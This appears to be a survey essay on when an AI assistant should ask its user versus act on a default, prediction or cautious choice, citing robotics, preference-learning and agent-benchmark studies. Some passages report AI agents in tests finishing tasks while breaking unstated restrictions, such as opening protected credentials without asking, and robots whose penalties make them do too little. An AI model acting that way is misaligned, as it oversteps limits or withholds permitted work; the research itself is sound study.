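Suppose there is a 5% chance that the grapes are for planting and a 95% chance that they are for a large salad. Seedless grapes would waste 20 minutes if the user wanted to plant them, and picking the seeds out of seeded grapes for the salad would take five. An assistant that is aware of both possibilities expects a regret of 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute from seedless grapes and 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 minutes from seeded ones, so seedless grapes are the better choice without asking. A truthful answer would remove that one minute of expected regret, which is twice the half-minute burden of answering, so the assistant should ask.

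An unaware assistant considers only people who want to eat the grapes. Even if someone handed it the question "Are these for planting?", neither answer would change its probabilities $b$ for what the person wants. In the value-of-information formula, $V(b_y)$ is then equal to $V(b)$ for every answer $y$, so the question is worth

$$\sum_y P(y)\,V(b) \;-\; V(b) \;=\; 0$$

The assistant calculates that asking would lose half a minute, after counting the burden of answering, so it doesn't ask. More precise probabilities won't help, because planting isn't among the possibilities it has considered.

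A language model's training data presumably included text about growing vines, so the model isn't strictly unaware of planting. But if it doesn't list planting as a possibility for this errand, the calculation gives the same result as if it were unaware.

### Learners that hear about what they lacked

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that can add new features and actions to its model. Its example is a farmer who has learned which seeds and fertilizer work best for barley. One year the crop is deformed, and a neighbour explains that the cause is a fungus that spreads in high temperatures and that fungicide prevents it. The farmer had never heard of either, and more years of planting would probably not have revealed them.

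The learner can tell from its own results that it has overlooked something that affects its reward. If two harvests are the same in every feature it believes is relevant but have different rewards, no reward function based on those features can be right. It then asks an expert an open-ended question, such as what matters to it besides the size of the harvest and the protein in the grain, and the expert might answer, "You care about bad publicity." If two pieces of advice seem to contradict each other, the learner asks what was different about the two occasions.

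Innes and colleagues tested this on ten randomly generated problems with 21 yes/no variables, including seven possible actions. The learner usually started with only two of the variables. It then received 3,000 pieces of evidence, a mixture of its own trials and messages from a simulated expert who was always right. Each message could introduce at most one new term.

Rewards ranged from 0 to 50. The table shows how much lower the average reward was under each learner's final policy than under the best possible policy.

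| Learner | Problem where the main learner did best | Problem where it did worst |
|---|---|---|
| Knew all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Started with two and added others | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Started with two and never added any | 1.85 | 3.05 |

Adding variables recovered most of what the learner lost by starting out unaware of them. But in the problem where this learner did best, its total reward over the whole period was less than 1% higher than that of the learner that never added variables. It ended with a much better policy but took much of the experiment to learn it.

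In one problem, an expert who stepped in at nearly every mistake sent 15 times as many messages as one who advised less often. The learner's policy improved sooner, but the total reward fell by 30% because each message took up a turn in which the learner could have earned reward.

The learner given everything from the start often needed three to eight times as much computing time as the one that had to discover features along the way. This supports starting with a short list of features and lengthening it only when the results don't make sense, to avoid recording either too much or too little. In one run of the barley problem, the learner that had to discover features reached a nearly optimal policy without ever finding weeds or insect infestation, neither of which affected its reward directly.

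The experiment makes the learner's task easier than an assistant's in several ways. The expert knows the whole problem, and the learner can observe a new feature as soon as it learns the feature's name. The reward also depends only on the situation, so two different rewards for what looks like the same case prove that the learner is missing a relevant feature. An assistant can't conclude this when a person praises the grapes on Sunday and complains about them on Monday, because the person might just be tired.

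### Corrections that make no sense

Robotics researchers have looked at how people correct a robot for signs that its model of their preferences leaves something out. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup. Suppose the robot's model allows for a preference about the cup's distance from the table, but not for a preference that the cup stay upright. When a person twists the arm to straighten the cup, the cup's distance from the table also changes slightly. An ordinary learning method treats that change as evidence of a preference about distance, so the robot starts to adjust the cup's distance from the table instead of its angle.

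Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate how well any preference it can represent explains the push. It compares the person's push $u$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Its confidence is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of a push and $\lambda$ is the weight the model puts on the person's effort. If the person pushes with a strength of 5 and a push of 4.9 would have had the same effect on the known features, the push makes sense and confidence is high. If a push of 1 would have been enough, confidence is about 24 times lower, and the person was probably trying to change something else.

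When its confidence is low, the robot barely changes what it believes. This protects it from learning the wrong lesson, but it still needs a way to learn the right one. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) adds this by having the robot ask the person to teach it a new feature when its confidence falls below a threshold.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes how a person can teach a robot a feature without naming it. The person guides the robot's arm from positions where the feature is strong to positions where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. In experiments with a real arm and a study of people using a simulated one, this method needed less data than one that learned from demonstrations of the whole task, and what the robot learned applied better to new situations.

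A robot's model can also include a feature that the robot has too little evidence about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot identifies such features, names them in plain language and requests demonstrations that cover them. This worked better than random requests in a simulation and in a study with a real robot. The method is effective at filling gaps the robot can name, but it can't reveal others.

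### When the wrong explanation fits

Bobu and colleagues point out a more basic limitation. When a person corrects a robot because they want something it has no feature for, the features it does have may still explain the correction fairly well. The robot then treats the unexplained part as noise. This happens more easily when the robot can represent more preferences, and only a lot more feedback can solve it.

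An assistant that records many details has the same problem. Suppose a person was happy with three earlier purchases but complains about the grapes they meant to plant. An irrelevant yes/no detail that is equally likely to be yes or no each time has a one-in-eight chance of being the same for the three earlier purchases and different for the grapes. About two or three out of 20 such details will fit this pattern by chance, and about 125 out of 1,000. The assistant may then conclude that the person dislikes shopping on Tuesdays, without detecting that something is missing.

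After ten earlier purchases without a complaint, only about one of the 1,000 details would still fit all ten by chance. More feedback helps, but it takes time to collect, and few people will buy grapes for planting often enough to provide it.

Both kinds of detection also work only after something has gone wrong. This is acceptable when the mistake is seedless grapes or a tilted cup that someone straightens before the coffee spills, but not for the catastrophes that Plaut and colleagues consider. Their learner asks before it acts, though only if its measure of similarity already includes whatever makes the case dangerous.

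### Asking an open-ended question

An assistant can ask about something it has no name for by using a more general question. Asking "What are the grapes for?" would have prevented the mistake, because the person knew they wanted to plant the seeds. This is probably a better question than "Is there anything else I should know?", since people usually know why they want an errand done but may not realize which details the assistant lacks.

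The assistant can't use the formula above to value such a question from the possibilities it has listed, but it can estimate the value from the answers to earlier questions. Suppose it has asked 500 open-ended questions, and ten considerations have come up exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, there is about a 2% chance that the next answer will include a consideration that hasn't come up before. Answering takes half a minute, so the assistant shouldn't ask about a fruit errand, where missing such a consideration would typically waste five minutes and the question is worth about 0.1 minutes. It should ask about a dinner for twelve, where missing one would waste an hour and the question is worth 1.2 minutes.

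That estimate covers only considerations people mention, and it assumes the assistant understands the answer. "I'm growing a vine" helps only if the assistant can work out that vines grow from seeds and that seedless grapes have none to plant. A language model can probably do that, but it would have more trouble recognizing the relevance of a family custom that isn't in its training data.

One answer may leave out something that matters. The expert in Innes and colleagues' example mentions bad publicity but not fungus, though the farmer cares about both. A real person would have to choose what to mention without knowing what the assistant has overlooked.

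Sometimes the assistant has the missing fact and only the person knows that it matters. Someone who would never cross a picket line won't mention this before sending an assistant to buy grapes unless they know about the strike. The assistant outside the shop can see people holding placards, even if it doesn't know that they affect the errand. A message such as "There are people with placards outside. Should I still go in?" lets the person recognize the picket line and decide. But the assistant would have to single out the placards, because reading a list of everything it can see would take the person longer than doing the shopping.

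## Acting without an answer

The message about the placards helps only if the person replies in time. If they are in a meeting, the assistant still has to decide whether to go into the shop, find another shop or come home. It also acts without an answer when asking would take more of the person's time than it could save, as with most small choices. In either case, it could do what most people would want, do something the person can undo, pick an option that hardly anyone would mind, or predict what this person would have said.

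### Doing what most people want

This kind of default requires knowledge about people in general, but not about the person making the request. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan model when such a default is better than a question and whom it disadvantages. They point out that leaving out details is often sensible. Someone who asks for a picture of a robot under a tree may slightly prefer an oak, but not enough to type it.

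In their model, each person has $n$ yes/no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Each preference departs from the group's taste with probability $p$, independently of the others. The program knows $p$ and the sizes of the groups. It asks about $k$ of the preferences and fills in the rest with the likeliest values. If it fills in $B$ of them wrongly, the person's utility is

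$$U = n - k - B$$

so a question costs as much as a wrong guess.

Suppose a program plans trips with ten choices each. Half of the travellers generally prefer museums and half prefer restaurants, but each choice goes against the traveller's general preference 10% of the time. If the program asks nothing, it gets five choices right on average. If it asks about one choice and copies the answer to the other nine, it gets 82% of those right (0.9² + 0.1²), for a utility of about 7.4. A second question lowers the utility to about 6.6, because the program makes the same guesses as before if the two answers agree and can only toss a coin if they conflict.

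Now suppose that 90% of travellers are in the museum group. If the program asks nothing and books museums, that group gets nine choices right on average and the restaurant group gets one, for an overall average of 8.2. If it asks one question and follows the answer, both groups have a utility of about 7.4. A program that maximizes the average therefore doesn't ask. The restaurant group's losses don't even out over time, because the same people get the wrong bookings on every trip.

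Park and colleagues find that asking nothing is best on average for every value of $p$ when groups are these sizes and there are three or six choices. With 30 choices, asking a question is sometimes worthwhile because the answer improves more guesses.

The model also covers programs that give extra weight to people who get poor results. In one case with 25 choices and equal groups, the best number of questions rises from four to six as this weight increases, then falls to two. It falls because answering questions lowers a person's utility so much that answering all of them leaves it at zero. The program can also hedge by booking some museums and some restaurants, so that nobody's bookings are all wrong.

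Asking questions is more worthwhile when the penalty for each one is smaller. Park and colleagues used rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, counting only each person's top two as liked. The program had to work out all ten preferences, and the penalty for a question was 0.3 times the penalty for a wrong guess. Asking only one or two questions wasn't worthwhile, and the average result was best with four. But stopping at four favoured people with common tastes. As the weight on poor results increased, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

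The model counts every wrong guess equally, so it suits preferences about seeds or sushi better than allergies, where a wrong guess can be dangerous. It also assumes that the program has accurate estimates of how common each taste is, but a language model's estimates may be skewed.

### Acting first and telling the person

The assistant can also buy the seedless grapes, send the person a photo of them and keep the receipt. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses *human-on-the-loop* to mean that a person oversees a system and may override it. The person has to look at the photo but needs to respond only if something is wrong.

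Let $c$ be the time it takes to answer a question, $r$ the time it takes to read a notice, and $q$ the chance that the action is wrong. Suppose the person catches a share $m$ of the mistakes in time and spends $f$ correcting each one, while a mistake they miss costs them $L$. Acting first is better than asking if

$$r + q\,\bigl(m f + (1-m) L\bigr) < c$$

Suppose a question takes a person 30 seconds to answer, a notice that the assistant has already acted takes 6 seconds to read, and the assistant is wrong 10% of the time. Correcting a mistake takes two minutes, and the person loses ten minutes to each one they miss. If they catch every mistake, acting first takes 18 seconds of their time on average. If they catch only half, it takes 42 seconds. Acting first therefore saves time only if they catch more than three quarters of the mistakes. Anthropic's testers caught a far smaller share of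 dangerous commands, even with a request for permission in front of them. A notice is probably easier to ignore, because the assistant doesn't wait for a response.

Silence is also hard to interpret. The person may be happy, may not have looked, or may have decided that a correction is more trouble than it's worth. Park and colleagues note that, for this last reason, a rational user can settle for a result that is good enough. If the wrong grapes cause half a minute of regret and exchanging them takes two minutes, the person will keep the grapes.

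Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that it bought the wrong kind of grapes, and that one in ten people with the wrong kind would complain. If it hears nothing, it should lower its estimate only to 37.5%. If the other nine would never complain about grapes, 49 more quiet weeks shouldn't lower it further. An assistant that counts each quiet week as approval will instead become almost certain that it is buying the right kind. The person could fix the mistake with one correction that covers all future purchases, but they have to realize that the assistant will otherwise keep repeating it.

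Most actions can be undone only for a while. A person can return grapes until someone cuts them up, and can stop an email until it goes out. The assistant can sometimes extend this period, for example by holding an email for ten minutes. When a harm is permanent, the person has to step in before it happens. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues wrote in *Trial without Error* that, for one common kind of trial-and-error learning system, having a person ready to intervene was then the only way to prevent every catastrophe during training. But a person who has to be ready at every moment can't attend to anything else.

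### Choosing something nobody would mind

If the assistant can't rely on a correction, it can look for an action that is acceptable under every preference it considers plausible, such as leaving the nuts out of a guest's lunch. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a program could find such an action without anyone pointing it out.

The program first learned to recognize handwritten digits. Ten of its eleven actions stood for the digits and earned a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh, which the researchers compare to asking for help, always earned 0.25. They then showed the program pictures of clothes and letters. The eleventh action is the better choice whenever the best guess has less than a one-in-four chance of being right. But an ordinary program, which estimated rewards with a single neural network, chose it for less than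 2% of the clothes.

The cautious program used 2,000 networks, each with a different starting point. Their predictions matched for the safe eleventh action, which earns 0.25, and mostly matched for digits, but differed for clothes. In its most cautious setting, the program repeatedly drew 20 networks and improved its plan using the one that predicted the lowest reward. When it planned for one picture at a time, it chose the safe action for 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters, but only 2% of new digits. When it made one plan for a whole set of pictures, it chose the safe action for only 29% of the clothes and 6% of the letters, because a network that predicts a low reward for the whole set may still predict a high one for a particular shoe.

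These were small networks, but two of the limits have little to do with their size. When the program planned for single letters and still guessed a digit, the letter usually looked like a digit, as *o* and *s* do, much as grapes for planting look like grapes for a salad. The researchers also made the eleventh action safe in every case, but a general-purpose assistant has no action that is always safe. Even doing nothing can be harmful, such as when a pipe has burst.

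The assistant also has fewer acceptable actions left as it tries to satisfy more of the preferences a user might plausibly have. Suppose each preference rules out a tenth of the 50 products in a shop, independently of the others. Twenty preferences leave about six products, and 100 will almost certainly leave none.

### Reading preferences from the surroundings

An assistant can sometimes rule out preferences by observing its surroundings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The vase is unbroken even though Alice has been walking around the room, so she has probably taken care to avoid it.

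Their method looks for the preferences θ that best explain the room. The probability that a person with preferences θ would have left it in its present state $s_0$ is

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \theta)$$

where the sum covers every sequence of past actions τ that ends in $s_0$. The robot picks the θ that makes this probability highest and combines it with the instruction.

Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase would break it on half of their trips across the room, and someone who does care would break it on 1% of them. After ten trips, an unbroken vase is about 926 times as likely if the person cares. If nobody ever walks near the vase, it is equally likely to be intact either way, so its condition is no evidence of whether the person cares.

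Shah and colleagues compared their method with following the instruction literally and with two methods for avoiding side effects. One penalizes any change to the room, and the other penalizes actions that make future states unreachable.

| Test | Instruction only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Preferences from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't break the vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
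| Don't break a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, with only a part-filled basket as a clue | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Replace the train's battery without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Don't break a vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The penalty for any change led the robot to break the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple and battery tests, the penalties made the robot do too little, so it left the apples on the trees and let the train run out of power. A penalty on irreversible effects also blocks the ones people want, such as cutting up fruit for a fruit salad.

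These tests show that too much caution can defeat the purpose of an errand, but not how much people lose to it in everyday use. A rough calculation suggests that small losses accumulate. If the assistant takes a safe option in 100 doubtful decisions a day and each causes 0.3 minutes of regret, the person loses 30 minutes. If it had guessed instead, at 0.2 minutes each as with the grapes, the person would have lost 20.

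The robot breaks the distant vase because Alice would have had no reason to go near it whether or not she cared about it. This happens only if the robot knows where she started. If she could have started anywhere, some of her possible routes pass the vase, so finding it intact is again evidence that she cared about it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes unrealistic assumptions, including that the robot already knows how the world works and has a list of relevant features.

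*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as one more choice a person has made, but such choices are often ambiguous. In the battery test, the robot couldn't tell whether Alice wanted the train to run or simply disliked batteries. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) notes that people also act on false beliefs and biases, so a few actions often fit several sets of preferences. A bowl of seeded grapes may mean that the person likes them, the shop had no others, or someone misread the label.

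### Predicting the answer

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano proposes replacing most questions with predictions. Each time the system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. If the coin comes up heads, the system consults the person. Either way, it predicts the answer they would give if the coin came up heads and acts on that prediction. At 2,000 decisions a day, the person would get one question every 50 days on average.

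Because the questions are so rare, the person can spend an hour on one, and their answer can arrive long after the decision. The system then learns to predict careful answers instead of the hurried approvals of someone who has seen 50 requests that day. Christiano argues against stopping the questions altogether because the person needs some practice and the system needs examples to learn from, though a very capable system could learn mostly from other things the person says and does.

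According to Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, such a system has to predict the rating that the person would give an action if the system asked them about it instead of taking it. So even a perfect prediction reproduces the person's mistakes.

Choosing questions at random also matters. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that if the system can't predict which decisions the person will check, the checked ones can't differ noticeably from the rest, so good results on the checks are evidence about the other decisions. An assistant that asks only when it is unsure is never corrected on its confident mistakes. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* instead has the system ask when its predictors disagree, but they may disagree at a bad time to stop and wait, or all be wrong in the same way.

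### How many answers to check

Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 decisions and asks about a random 1% of them. The person answers 100 questions, which takes 50 minutes at half a minute each. If one decision in 1,000 contains a particular error, the chance that at least one of the checks includes it is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 10\%$$

A 95% chance would take about 3,000 checks, or 25 hours of answering. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because an assistant that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 checks.

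The assistant can do better by checking serious decisions more often. Suppose the ten errors all fall among 200 decisions about health or large sums of money. Asking about a random half of those also takes 100 questions, but it raises the chance of including at least one error to 99.9%. However, the assistant has to know which decisions are serious. And if the answer comes after the decision, a check can reveal a pattern of mistakes but can't prevent the mistake it finds.

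Predictions can also each be reasonable and still add up to a serious failure. In a discussion on Arbital, one participant imagines something important that a person would say in one round out of 100. The most likely prediction for any single round leaves it out, so a system that always follows the most likely prediction will never account for it. For example, a person might tell the assistant on one shopping trip in 100 to stop and review its spending, but an assistant that acts only on its most likely prediction would never do that review.

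### How well models predict individuals

All of this depends on how good the predictions are. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins, language models meant to answer as a particular person would. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and compared their answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job.

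Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average gap between prediction and answer, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The correlation measures how well the predictions capture differences between people.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
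| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Age, income, politics and other demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding the 500 answers made the predictions hardly more accurate than using demographics alone, though it helped somewhat in telling people apart. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The twins' answers were also closer to the model's answers without any information about the person than to the person's own answers. An assistant that relies on such predictions would often follow a default based on most people without detecting it. The twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education, or strong political views, and a default may already serve some of these people badly.

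Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reach a similar conclusion from 12 psychology experiments. In one, the twins closely matched the average effect of rewording a question, but among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between the twins' answers and individual people's was only 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. In a study of political attitudes, where knowing someone's party should help, the best model (GPT-5.4) reached 0.222.

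Real answers from some of the people corrected most of the models' average errors, but those answers can't supply information about individuals that the predictions lack. Similarly, if the assistant wrongly predicts that nearly everyone wants seeded grapes, random checks will correct the overall estimate but may not reveal which people do want them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also found that predictions based on people's writing often stayed close to population averages, with GPT-4 a partial exception.

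Predictions can be much more accurate when they concern one familiar kind of decision. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a program that predicts whether a person will let an assistant share their data, based on their past decisions and those of similar users. Overall, 85.1% of its predictions were correct, rising to 94.4% for those made with high confidence. Some of that accuracy may come from decisions on which most people agree. Still, predicting someone's next grape purchase from 50 earlier ones is more like this task than like guessing their views on hiring software. Even at 94.4% accuracy, about one prediction in 18 is wrong, which is acceptable for buying grapes but not for decisions that could injure someone.

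### Comparing the four on one errand

Suppose the assistant has to bring grapes to a party while the person is in meetings. It doesn't know whether they want seeds, and it doesn't know whether a toddler is coming, who could choke on a whole grape. As before, there is a 40% chance that seedless grapes are the wrong choice, at half a minute of regret. There is a 2% chance of a toddler, in which case whole grapes cause an average regret of 500 minutes. (Most toddlers would be fine, but choking would be far worse than that.)

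The default is whole, seedless grapes. If the assistant gives notice of this, the person spends 0.1 minutes reading it. They won't bother to correct the choice about seeds, but if a toddler is coming, there is an 80% chance that they see the notice in time and spend five minutes cutting up the grapes. The cautious assistant buys a small bag of each kind, a loss equivalent to 0.4 minutes, and has the shop cut up the grapes, which makes them slightly worse and causes a minute of regret if no toddler comes. The predicting assistant is right about seeds 85% of the time, but it predicts "whole" because no toddler has come before. The table shows the person's average loss in minutes.

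| Method | Seeds | Toddler |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.2 | 10 |
| Action with notice | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Cautious action | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Predicted answer | 0.08 | 10 |

If the person were free to answer, asking them a half-minute question would be worse than any of the four methods in the seeds case, but better than any of them in the toddler case.

Defaults and predictions suit frequent, trivial choices. Predictions are better for someone with unusual tastes, if they are based on that person's own past choices. Random checks can catch errors common enough to appear in a small sample. A notice is most useful for moderate mistakes that the person will spot and can undo, such as a badly timed booking.

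In rare, serious cases, the assistant should take a precaution if there is an easy one, and otherwise try to reach the person before it acts. It can still use predictions if it takes unlikely possibilities into account. A 2% chance that a toddler will eat the grapes justifies cutting them up, even though the person would most likely say "whole" if asked.

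## How language-model agents handle missing instructions

An ordinary language-model agent writes out its next step, which may be an action or a question, without first calculating expected regret. It therefore may not ask a question even when the answer would be worth having. Researchers have tested how well agents choose between acting and asking by deliberately leaving something out of a request.

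### How the tests work

Most of these tests start with complete instructions for a task that agents can already do. The researchers delete a detail and measure how much worse the agent does. Then they let the agent ask questions of a second language model, which plays the user, and measure how much of the lost performance the agent recovers.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, built 285 incomplete tasks by deleting instructions from three existing sets of long assignments. A language model splits the instructions into pieces and estimates how much the task depends on each piece and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers delete one or two important pieces that are hard to guess, then run agents on what is left. Some deletions make success impossible, some make it depend on luck, and some make no difference. The benchmark includes all three kinds but leaves out deletions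 that only produce a different, equally clear request. For example, cutting the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request for all users, so an agent has no reason to ask.

The simulated user sees the original instructions. It answers questions about the deleted pieces and tells the agent to use its own judgment about everything else.

### What simulated users leave out

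A simulated user of this kind has precise preferences, replies at once and never gets annoyed. Real users may say "whatever's easiest", change their minds halfway through, or pick the first option because they're in a hurry. The tests therefore leave out most of the problems with asking questions in practice.

Testing agents with users who always answer well probably makes questions look more useful than they are. Suppose questions raise an agent's success rate by 31 points in such a test. If a real person gives a usable answer only 70% of the time, the gain falls to about 22 points, even if the other answers do no harm.

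Simulated users can also err in the other direction. Some reveal only what the agent asks for, but a real person asked "Seeded or seedless?" might reply "Seedless, and cut them up, there's a toddler coming." Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, made their simulated user strict on purpose because they were using it to train a model. If any question gets the user to reveal the whole goal, training won't teach the model to ask specific ones.

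### What missing details cost

In February 2026, Pu and colleagues tested five models that were then among the strongest. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in a set of 100 that require several software tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The last column shows the points recovered per question asked.

| Model | Complete instructions | Details missing | Details missing, can ask | Attempts with a question | Gain per question |
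|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% | 0.15 |

(Another table in the paper gives Gemini 3 Pro's recovery as 31 points instead of 26, but the breakdown by number of deleted pieces fits 26.)

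Asking the simulated user for missing details recovered between 21 and 32 points, but no model returned to its original level, even though the user could have supplied every missing detail. The size of the loss is a poor guide to how much agents would lose on everyday requests, because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that three of the models had already solved, and half of the deletions removed details that agents couldn't do without.

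GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both recovered 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about two and a half times as many questions to do it.

The models differed more on 100 software repairs with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, and its success rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above the 88% it reached with complete instructions. Gemini 3 Pro asked in 12% of attempts and gained four points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing. It still solved 79% without help, perhaps because it could work out many of the details from the code. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the third set, which had 85 office tasks, the gains were four to seven points, or about four to six tasks.

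### Telling the agent that questions are costly

Pu and colleagues also added a note to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions about how available the user was. The table shows how many questions the model asked in 300 attempts and how much progress it regained, measured by the share of intermediate checks it passed.

| Note about the user | Questions | Progress regained (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer, so do not guess | 266 | 25.6 |
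| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Very busy, so interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

Extra questions became less useful as the model asked more of them. With no note, it asked 62 more questions than it did for the very busy user, and regained one more point for about every nine. When the user was waiting, it asked 80 more than with no note, and regained one more point for about every 35.

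How often the model asked also depended somewhat on whether it needed the answer. It asked about once per attempt when the user was waiting and an essential detail was missing, but only about once in every four or five attempts when the user was very busy and the model could do without the detail.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 adjusts in the right direction when someone tells it that a question is a burden. But the average gain per question was about the same with a note describing a very busy user as with no note, which suggests that the model mostly asked fewer questions and didn't choose them much better. Nobody measured how much the questions would have burdened a real person.

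Another language model then checked the questions for faults. Among attempts in which the agent asked something, it marked 38% of GPT-5.2's as including needless questions, compared with 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. But it marked 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's as failing to ask for something the agent needed, compared with 21% of GPT-5.2's. It found poorly targeted questions in at least 35% of these attempts for every model. The most common fault was packing several questions into one, though a busy person might prefer that to several messages. These are one model's judgments, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the differences between models.

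### When the missing detail is a restriction

In October 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, *AM-Bench*, on five newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, two DeepSeek V4 models and GLM-5.3. They tested each model in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its context and manages its use of tools. Each of the 48 tasks had a complete version and six damaged ones, in which the goal, the context or a restriction was ambiguous or missing. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

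The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task, and the percentage in which it did so without breaking a restriction.

| Instructions | Finished | Finished within the restrictions | Estimate if the user had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
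| Missing context | 21.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Ambiguous restriction | 72.3 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Missing restriction | 77.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so the last column is an estimate. If $C$ is 1 when the agent asked something and 0 when it didn't, and $J$ is 1 when the run succeeded, Huang and colleagues replace each run's result with

$$(1-C)\,J + C\,F$$

where $F$ is the average success of the same model and harness on the same task with complete instructions. The estimate is probably generous, because it assumes that one question gets the agent everything it lacked.

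The table also gives a rough idea of how often agents asked. No run with a missing restriction succeeded without asking, so the estimated 3.2 points must all come from runs in which the agent asked. If about 77% of those would have succeeded with complete instructions, agents asked in only about 4% of runs. The same reasoning suggests they asked in at least about 30% of runs when the goal was missing. Agents tend to get stuck when they don't know what to produce, but they finish the job even if they don't know what is off limits.

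The zero is partly a product of the design, since an agent can't follow a rule that nobody has told it about. But some of these rules concerned access to protected profiles and credentials, and an agent could at least have asked before opening them. (When an agent in Pu and colleagues' tests lacked a constraint, it was usually something like a threshold or a date range, and questions recovered much of the loss.)

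Agents may be less likely to ask about a vague request than about one that is obviously missing information. They succeeded less often when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, but the estimates reverse this order because agents asked about missing goals much more often. Pu and colleagues similarly noticed that Gemini 3 Flash often made a confident wrong guess in response to a vague phrase such as "the file".

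More capable models didn't do better with damaged instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the lowest averages across the six damaged versions, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average, at 24.8%. The order of the models stays the same in the estimates that account for the GPT models stopping to ask and getting no reply, so that doesn't fully explain their low averages.

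In AM-Bench, how often agents asked questions depended more on the harness, the software that runs the model, than on the model itself. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. A finding that a model asks too little may therefore apply only to the harness it was tested in. AM-Bench also limited each run to five minutes and included no Claude or Gemini models.

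### Asking about the person

An agent can have complete instructions and still not know how the person wants the result. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on questions in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, with a simulated user who wanted the answer explained in a particular way. One user might want plain language and reassurance about a medical problem, while another might want technical terms. The models, all from October 2025 or earlier, included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

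Each model answered without knowing anything about the user, again after a conversation of up to five turns, and once more with a full list of the user's preferences. Graders, also language models, rated how well each explanation suited the user. The main score is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{after asking} - \text{generic}}{\text{with full list} - \text{generic}}$$

so 100 means that asking worked as well as knowing everything from the start, and a negative score means that the generic answer suited the user better.

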